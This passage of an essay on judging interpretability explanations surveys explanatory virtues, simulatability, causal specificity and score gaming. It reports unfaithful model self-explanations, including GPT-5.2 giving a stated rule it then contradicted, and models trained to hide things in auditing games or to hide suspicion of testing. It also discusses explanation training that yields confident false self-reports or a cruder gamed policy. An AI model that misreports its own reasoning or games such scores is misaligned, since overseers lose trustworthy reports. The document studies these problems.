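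Both accounts were tested on 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset account's accuracy guarantee was 0% for every network. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which did not fit the account. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and in others, some of the pairs were missing. Among the networks without these faults, the average guarantee was 92%.

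The 0% result is weak evidence against the coset account. The account doesn't specify how to choose the neurons' numbers or output weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for them in their proof, and they admit that some of these assumptions may have been unnecessary. They also support a rival account. They did more damage to the coset account by repeating the interventions on a network it cannot fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing the interventions did little to confirm the account, although failing them could have refuted it.

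The unified account is more specific than the earlier ones but covers fewer networks. All 100 networks have the properties the two earlier teams reported, but only about half have the full structure the unified account describes. For the rest, the earlier descriptions are still the best available.

### Virtues with formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute to show why the field needs general criteria for choosing between explanations. Jaburi also co-wrote the unified account. Their *Evaluating Explanations* lists explanatory virtues, which are properties that give a reason to think an explanation is true. Several come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo's *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), which treats an explanation E as assigning a probability to every possible set of observations. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the observations that E was built to explain.

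| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(x given E) |
| Descriptiveness | Sum of log P(xᵢ given E) over the separate observations |
| Co-explanation | Log of accuracy − descriptiveness |
| Precision | Log of accuracy, averaged over the data to expect if E is true |
| Power | Descriptiveness, averaged in the same way |
| Unification | Precision − power |
| Parsimony | Number of entities that E posits (fewer is better) |
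| Conciseness | Length of E in bits (shorter is better) |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest program that produces E (shorter is better) |
| Fruitfulness | P(new observations given E) |
| Being hard to vary | E is a local maximum of log P(x given E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity |

They also want an explanation to be consistent, to be plausible given background knowledge, and to appeal to general laws, though they have no formula for the last of these. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

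Co-explanation is the least familiar of these quantities. Suppose E predicts that two yes-or-no observations always agree, with yes and no equally likely, and both turn out to be yes. E assigned this outcome a probability of 1/2, so the log of its accuracy is −1 (in base 2). It also assigned each observation a probability of 1/2 by itself, so its descriptiveness is −1 − 1 = −2. Its co-explanation is therefore −1 − (−2) = 1 bit, which is the credit for predicting that the two would agree. Unification is also 1 bit, because co-explanation would be the same if both observations were no.

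Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to assess four methods. They grade each method on each virtue as good, moderate or poor, without calculating any of the quantities. Compact proofs do best overall, and clustering fails to qualify as mechanistic at all. Their main reasons are these:

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Testable, and using fewer clusters makes it simpler | Gives no causal mechanism |
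| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate on new data, with one set of features for a whole layer | Can be ad hoc, since some features hardly affect the output |
| Circuits | Causal, and accurate under interventions | Rarely connect one task to another or appeal to laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy, precision and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to scale them to large models |

The comparison is slightly unfair because compact proofs only evaluate explanations, such as circuits, that have to come from another method.

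### Problems with the definitions

An explanation that predicts every observation with certainty gets no credit for co-explanation or unification. Suppose a third explanation implies that both observations will be yes:

| According to the explanation | Log of accuracy | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observations are two independent coin flips | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| They always agree | −1 | −2 | 1 |
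| Both are certain to be yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last explanation is the most accurate, but it has the same co-explanation as the coin flips. Each observation is already certain, so the link between them has nothing left to explain.

This is a serious problem for neural networks, which are usually deterministic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a complete record of a network's arithmetic lacks unification because it treats every input separately. That seems right, but a short algorithm that predicts every output exactly also scores zero on their formula. The formula measures how much the predictions depend on each other, whereas Friedman and Kitcher were concerned with how many phenomena follow from a few assumptions. The length of the explanation better distinguishes the algorithm from the record, because an algorithm shared across inputs has to be stated only once.

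The definition of "hard to vary" has a different weakness. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, who must spend part of each year in the underworld. Other gods would do just as well, so the myth is easy to vary. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary because changing any detail makes its predictions wrong.

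The formula doesn't clearly separate the Demeter myth from the tilt explanation. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves both accuracy and complexity unchanged, so the myth can still be a local maximum if ties are allowed. If ties are not allowed, the tilt explanation fails too, since we could swap one of its words for a synonym of the same length. Cutting out the gods would make the myth shorter without making it less accurate, but that takes many edits, and a local maximum is only compared with its near neighbours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure nearness by the number of edits but do not say how many edits count as near.

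The choice of complexity measure also matters. If k is length in bits, maximising the score means minimising the total length of a two-part code. In the earlier example, this total was 509 bits for a rule that was right on 99% of prompts and 600 bits for a rule that was always right, so the first rule scores higher. The second rule is not hard to vary if a few edits turn it into the first, but it may be hard to vary if turning it into the first would take a complete rewrite. If k instead counts entities and both rules posit the same number, the rule that is always right scores higher.

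### Measuring explanatory power

Philosophers have also tried to measure how well a hypothesis h explains a single piece of evidence e. In 2011, Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

The result ranges from −1, when h rules e out, to 1, when h guarantees it. An older measure by the statistician I. J. Good is log [P(e | h) / P(e)], the number of bits by which h makes e less surprising.

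Suppose hypothesis h has prior probability 0.2, and evidence e has probability 0.9 if h is true and 0.4 if h is false. Then P(e) = 0.5, P(h | e) = 0.36 and P(h | not e) = 0.04. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure is 0.32/0.40 = 0.8, and Good's is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits. If we add the result of an unrelated fair coin flip to the evidence, Good's measure stays the same, but Schupbach and Sprenger's falls to 0.42.

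The two measures differ most when a hypothesis guarantees the evidence. Schupbach and Sprenger's measure is then 1, however surprising the evidence was, while Good's measure is 1 bit for a single yes-or-no output and 1,000 bits for a thousand independent ones. Good's measure therefore better reflects how much of a network's behaviour an explanation covers.

Another simple measure, from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is the difference P(e | h) − P(e). Chajewska and Halpern, in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013), prefer the ratio of these probabilities. Increases from 0.01 to 0.10 and from 0.80 to 0.90 are similar as differences, but the first multiplies the probability by 10 and the second by only 1.125.

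None of these measures helps to choose between explanations that pass the same tests. The prior probability of h cancels out of Schupbach and Sprenger's formula, which leaves only P(e | h) and P(e). Rival explanations of the same evidence share P(e), so all the measures rank them only by P(e | h), which is their accuracy. Halpern and Pearl make this point about Gärdenfors's measure. Their own measure also requires a causal link, so a falling barometer does not count as an explanation of rain.

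Good later proposed a stronger measure that does take the prior into account. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives it as

log [P(e | h) × P(h)^γ / P(e)], with γ between 0 and 1.

If two explanations both guarantee the evidence but one was 1,024 times more probable beforehand, that one scores 5 bits higher when γ is 1/2. If each extra bit in an explanation's statement halves its prior probability, the formula becomes a two-part code in which a bit of explanation counts γ times as much as a bit of error. The choice between equally accurate explanations then depends on their simplicity, which varies with the language used to state them, and on a value of γ that someone has to choose.

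Fruitfulness is the only virtue on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list that requires new evidence. Two explanations that have matched on every test so far may predict different results for an untried intervention, as the matrix and coset accounts did for the absolute value. The unified account's explanation of why networks prefer one representation counts less toward its fruitfulness, because Chughtai and colleagues had already published the frequencies.

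### From separate circuits to general theories

Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge researchers to look for principles that hold across many networks instead of cataloguing individual circuits. Researchers have begun to do this for only a few tasks, including group operations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive from the mathematics of training how two-layer networks come to use representations. Their description is most complete for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo 113. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to longer sequences and finds that networks learn the most important features first. An explanation of one network is more credible if a theory of training predicts that similar networks will have the same structure.

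Language models have no comparable theory, so Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, try to build general claims from circuits that researchers have already found. They describe each circuit with two signatures. The functional signature records the causal effects of the circuit's components and the roles of the tokens involved. The architectural signature is a set of logical rules about how the circuit is put together, leaving out details that depend on the model's size.

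They learn these rules by inductive logic programming, which takes examples stated as logical facts and searches for general rules that cover them. They compare rules using θ-subsumption. One rule subsumes another if we can substitute terms for its variables so that all of its conditions appear among the other's. For example, the rule "head X feeds a later head Y" subsumes the rule "head X feeds a later head Y, and Y feeds the output", so any circuit that fits the second also fits the first. Two findings from models of different sizes can then support the same general claim even though they involve different heads.

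The functional signatures distinguished tasks in which attention heads copy information from tasks in which MLPs bind information together. The architectural rules separated kinds of circuit substantially better than standard graph comparison methods, and they generalized to other model sizes and families. Comparing circuits by these signatures and rules is more useful than counting the connections they share.

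The rules still depend on the circuits from which they are learned. If a search could equally have returned a circuit with few of the same connections, the rule may reflect biases in the search method. A rule can also be too general to exclude much. For example, almost any transformer circuit satisfies the rule that one head feeds a later one. Learning the rules from several circuits for each task would show which rules hold regardless of the circuit chosen.

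## What interpreters want that the scores leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model uses about 205 pieces to account for a single prediction. Even if those pieces had reproduced the model perfectly, someone who read them all would probably still not know what the model would do with a slightly different sentence. People who ask for an explanation usually want to follow it, learn what each part does, get an answer to their own question at a suitable level of detail, and find the explanation useful. Faithfulness, description length and proof do not measure these things. Philosophers and researchers have tried to define each of them precisely, with mixed success.

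### Predicting the model from its explanation

One way to test whether somebody has grasped an explanation is to ask them what the model will do next. An explanation has simulatability to the extent that it helps a person, or another model standing in for a person, predict the model's outputs. Typically, the predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses its answer to a related question, both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

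gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that 18 language models wrote for their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models used the explanations to predict how the explaining model would answer related questions. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, corresponding to increases in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and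 kill the four men.

People seem to benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because the explanation contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. The language models that Hong and Roth used as judges improved by 15 to 30 percentage points on average, and a judge's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A good score from an automated predictor is therefore weak evidence that a person would understand the explanation.

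Automated predictors can also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that infers a person's profession from a biography. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the examples, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the class names scored over 70%, because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed little. For the class "dentist", one method offered the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the set of professions that included dentists.

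Writing style is also a poor guide to how helpful an explanation is. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that explanations that filled a fixed template with a relevant sentence from the text were substantially more helpful than more fluent ones.

An explanation could get a perfect simulatability score without being mechanistic, because a model could describe its own habits accurately without describing any step of its computation. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of themselves helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and they infer that models have some privileged access to how they work. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. They found no such advantage, since each model predicted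 the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results may differ because the first study tested explanations by large models and the second tested trained predictions by small ones.

### Short explanations in alien concepts

An explanation can be hard to understand because it is long or because its terms mean nothing to the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a network uses with those people understand. People can learn some of the concepts they lack. Few people would have thought of adding remainders with sines and cosines before Nanda and colleagues found a network doing it, but the method is easy to follow once explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it and no explanation could make people understand it.

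A network that used concepts alien to humans might still have a short and faithful explanation. Description length would not show whether people could understand that explanation, because it measures only the number of bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that this rarely happens. Under the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such systems, given enough time and aids such as good notation and external memory; under the weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture covers only systems within a certain "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, but they consider the weak form essential to the field. They compare the conjecture to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other, an analogy they take from David Deutsch.

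The analogy does not settle much. A patient person with enough paper could already predict every output of a network correctly by doing its arithmetic by hand, but nobody would call that understanding. The conjecture and the simulatability test therefore both need a limit on the reader's time and effort. With such a limit, it no longer helps that one computer can eventually simulate another, because people would have to do it quickly enough.

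Interpretability's successes are also biased evidence for optimism, because researchers publish the mechanisms they managed to understand. A mechanism built from concepts unfamiliar to humans would appear in their results only as unexplained error.

### What a part does, and what it is for

Suppose that ablating an attention head reduces the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 1. The head may have raised the logit of "Mary" by copying that name, or lowered the logit of "John" because that name had already appeared twice. A circuit that includes the head gets the same faithfulness score in either case, so a reader can tell from the score that the head matters but not what it does.

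To find out which role the head plays, we can follow the advice of Hu and colleagues and test predictions that follow from only one of the two roles. If the head copies the name that occurs once, replacing "Mary" with "Susan" should make it raise the score of "Susan" without affecting the score of "John". If it suppresses the repeated name, the same replacement should make little difference to what it does. We can distinguish these hypotheses by looking at the two logits separately, but not from an average change in the logit gap.

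Knowing what each part does is not enough to know how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in a region of the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. The two sides might have maintained this activity independently, backed each other up, or depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered afterward. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The researchers concluded that either side could maintain the plan and that the connection between them let one restore the other, which they could not have learned by measuring the effect of each side separately.

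Causal abstraction is the best available attempt to formalise a part's role, as long as the alignment map is sensibly restricted. The high-level algorithm also specifies how its variables depend on one another, which covers much of what Hu and colleagues mean by organisation.

"What is it for?" can also be a question about purpose. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that some heads in the name-picking circuit push against the right answer to limit the loss from confident mistakes. One could test this by ablating those heads on ordinary text and checking whether the loss from such mistakes rises. Even if it does, showing that training preserved the heads for that reason would require evidence from the training process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deliberately exclude explanations by purpose from their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

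### The right level of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992 with a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo prefers to say that the red colour caused her to peck, and even calls it false that the scarlet colour did. "Scarlet" is too specific because it suggests that she might not have pecked at crimson. Woodward explains in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* that a proportional claim represents the full range of dependencies relevant to the effect.

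Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a network. Suppose a researcher tests an attention head on sentences about Mary, confirms by patching that it copies "Mary", and calls it a Mary-copying head. The description passes every test on those sentences, but it is too narrow if the head copies any name.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use information theory to measure how closely an effect depends on a cause. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect, or how many bits we learn about the effect from the value to which we set the cause. Suppose that we show Sophie scarlet, crimson, blue and green targets equally often. She pecks half of the time, so whether she pecks carries 1 bit. A related quantity, the variation of information, adds the bits in the cause that make no difference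 to the effect and the bits in the effect that the cause leaves undetermined:

| Cause | Bits in the cause | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet or not | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Exact colour | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual information ranks "scarlet or not" below redness, but it ranks the exact colour as high as redness. The variation of information also penalises the exact colour for distinguishing scarlet from crimson and blue from green, so it favours redness, as Yablo does. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, applies measures of this kind to the wider debate about causes at different levels.

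Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity is undefined until someone supplies a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If we never show Sophie a crimson target, "scarlet or not" and "red or not" become the same variable and score equally. The researcher who tested only sentences about Mary made the same mistake, and no formula applied to those sentences could reveal it.

A good score also does not guarantee that an explanation is at the right level of abstraction. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's account favours explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost vacuous. The second problem also affects the measures in the table. "Something that makes Sophie peck" gets a perfect score because it divides the targets just as "red" does, but it explains nothing.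 The alignment maps that compute the answer themselves have a similar fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a possible remedy by Michael Strevens. He removes details from a causal account as long as the rest still entails the effect, but does not merge causes that work through very different physical processes. For example, a rock and a sonic boom can both break a window, but they cannot be merged into the single cause "a rock or a sonic boom". For a network, limiting how complicated the alignment map can be prevents some merges of this kind, but there is no agreed standard for which activations are similar enough to merge.

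Philosophers also disagree about whether more detail makes an explanation better. Elliott Sober has suggested that particular carcinogens explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that any one carcinogen accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. Similarly, a neuron that detects curves at one orientation explains only a few of the images that a detector for all curves would.

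One practical test is to fix the coarse variable and change the details. If the effect stays the same, the coarse variable screens off the details. Redness screens off the shade from Sophie's pecking because she pecks at any shade of red. Causal scrubbing tests the same property in a network, but it doesn't penalise unnecessary detail.

### An answer to the question someone asked

In van Fraassen's analysis of why-questions, the quality of an explanation depends on who is asking. The asker's interests determine which alternatives the observed outcome is compared with and what counts as relevant, so the same true statement can be an excellent answer for one person and useless to another.

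Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of every name, and head B adds 1 to the logit of the name that occurs once:

| Question | Effect of head A | Effect of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Why "Mary" rather than "John"? | 0 | 1 |
| Why "Mary" rather than "the"? | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 |

Someone asking the first question needs to hear only about head B, while someone asking the second should hear about head A first. The average ranks the two heads equally, which doesn't suit either question.

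A score can allow for this by taking the question as an input. Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how strongly it favours the actual outcome over the alternatives. The logit difference measures this for a pair of words, because it equals the logarithm of the odds between them. The asker still has to choose the question, but can state the contrast, the set of inputs and the required precision before anyone calculates a score. Combining scores for different questions requires weights that reflect how much the asker cares about each one. We can compare two explanations without weights only if one does at least as well as the other on every question.

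Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) show in *Necessary or Sufficient?* that how important a fact seems to a real model's output can depend on whether we measure its necessity or its sufficiency. They asked eight language models to recommend a financial advisor for 100 invented clients and to name the three facts about each client that most influenced the choice. To score a fact's necessity, they changed only that fact and counted how often the recommendation changed. To score its sufficiency, they hid the other 17 facts and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. Among the facts a model had named, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. It was 0.38 to 0.87 in a second task, where the models rated the risk of prompts.

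The right ranking depends on what the reader wants to know. A client who wants to know what would have changed the recommendation needs the first, and an auditor who wants to know which facts were enough to produce it needs the second. But a model's explanation can be inadequate for both. In 58% of the recommendations, the model left out at least one fact that was more influential than one it had named, whichever score the researchers used.

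How exact an explanation must be also depends on what the asker plans to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to make a crude change to a model can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its performance. Simulatability likewise depends on both the explanation and the reader, so researchers should report who the readers were.

### Does it help with a task?

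An explanation can answer the original question well and still be useless on new inputs. An explanation scores well on fruitfulness if it makes correct new predictions, but many researchers want a more practical test of whether people with the explanation do a job better than people without it.

Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this kind. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits each prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misdescribed the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had probably misled the model.

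The researchers then gave another AI system the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also read the target model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a system that describes activations in words, or a model trained to answer questions about them. None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies, even after the researchers tried to improve how the predictors used the tools.

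All three kinds of tool had done well in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something and an investigator has to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think those games are easier because the training leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions in words included the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases.

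The test let the tools read activations but not change them, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. It therefore shows nothing about circuits found by patching. Anyone with access to the model could also have found the causes of the behaviours without the tools, by editing the prompt.

Interpretability researchers have disagreed openly about how much weight to give such tests since December 2025, when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a more pragmatic approach. The team suggested choosing problems that matter for safety and judging methods by measurable progress on them, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their experience with sparse autoencoders supports this. The field had put a lot of work into the method, but simpler techniques detected harmful requests at least as well, which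 a faithfulness score would not have revealed.

Leo Gao of OpenAI responded by defending the goal of full understanding. The best evidence for this view comes from small language models that Gao's team trained with most of their weights set to zero. For tasks such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the team could trace small circuits and describe what each part did. But these tasks are easy, and the models are much less efficient to train than ordinary ones. ARC, which also wants complete explanations, has not yet explained the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo.

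Karvonen and colleagues' result supports the pragmatists' view that a tool can look informative without helping, and that success in one artificial task may not carry over to another. But one reason Karvonen and colleagues suggest for the failure is that activations alone may not contain the causal relationships. Better tools would then need access to the weights or circuits, which would support the other side's case for studying mechanisms more thoroughly.

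Usefulness is also hardest to measure in the cases that matter most. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so, and nobody has an independent answer to check the results against. Researchers can only test the tools on easier questions and hope they stay reliable on the harder ones. A sufficiently complete account of the mechanism would itself be evidence, but nobody has one for a large model, so for now the easier tests are the best evidence available. Even so, being useful is not enough to make something an explanation, since a barometer helps predict storms without explaining them.

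### When the score becomes the target

A measure that captures only one of the things interpreters want can still rule out bad explanations. If predictors had room to improve but did no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation gave them no information they could use. If an attention head supposedly copies names but its effect stays the same when the name changes, the proposed role is wrong. Such tests work best when whoever produced the explanation was not trying to maximise the score.

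Poché and colleagues replaced the names of the classes with labels such as "Class_1" so that predictors couldn't guess the answer from the names. They then added a deliberately empty explanation, that the classifier predicted "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon". It scored highest of all the concept-based explanations because it revealed which class each label stood for. A system that searched for explanations by this score would learn to reveal what the labels stand for.

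Training on explanations can produce subtler failures. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations from the agent's investigations. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific edits that often would not have had the stated effect. Testing only weak predictors would have made the training look successful.

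*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes simulatability as a training objective, which rewards explanations that let an outside judge predict the model's behavior. One of its examples of an easy-to-use explanation is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This explanation would be valuable for monitoring if it were true, but the rule it describes would be a bad policy. If training can change both the explanation and the model, it can raise the score by making the model follow a cruder rule, which would make the explanation accurate but the model worse.

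Poché and colleagues recommend always including a baseline explanation that leaks the labels, using several predictors, and testing more of the cases where the model is wrong. Researchers can also hold out some interventions from the search and the training. Compact proofs are harder to game, but a proof can give a tight bound even if nobody can follow it.
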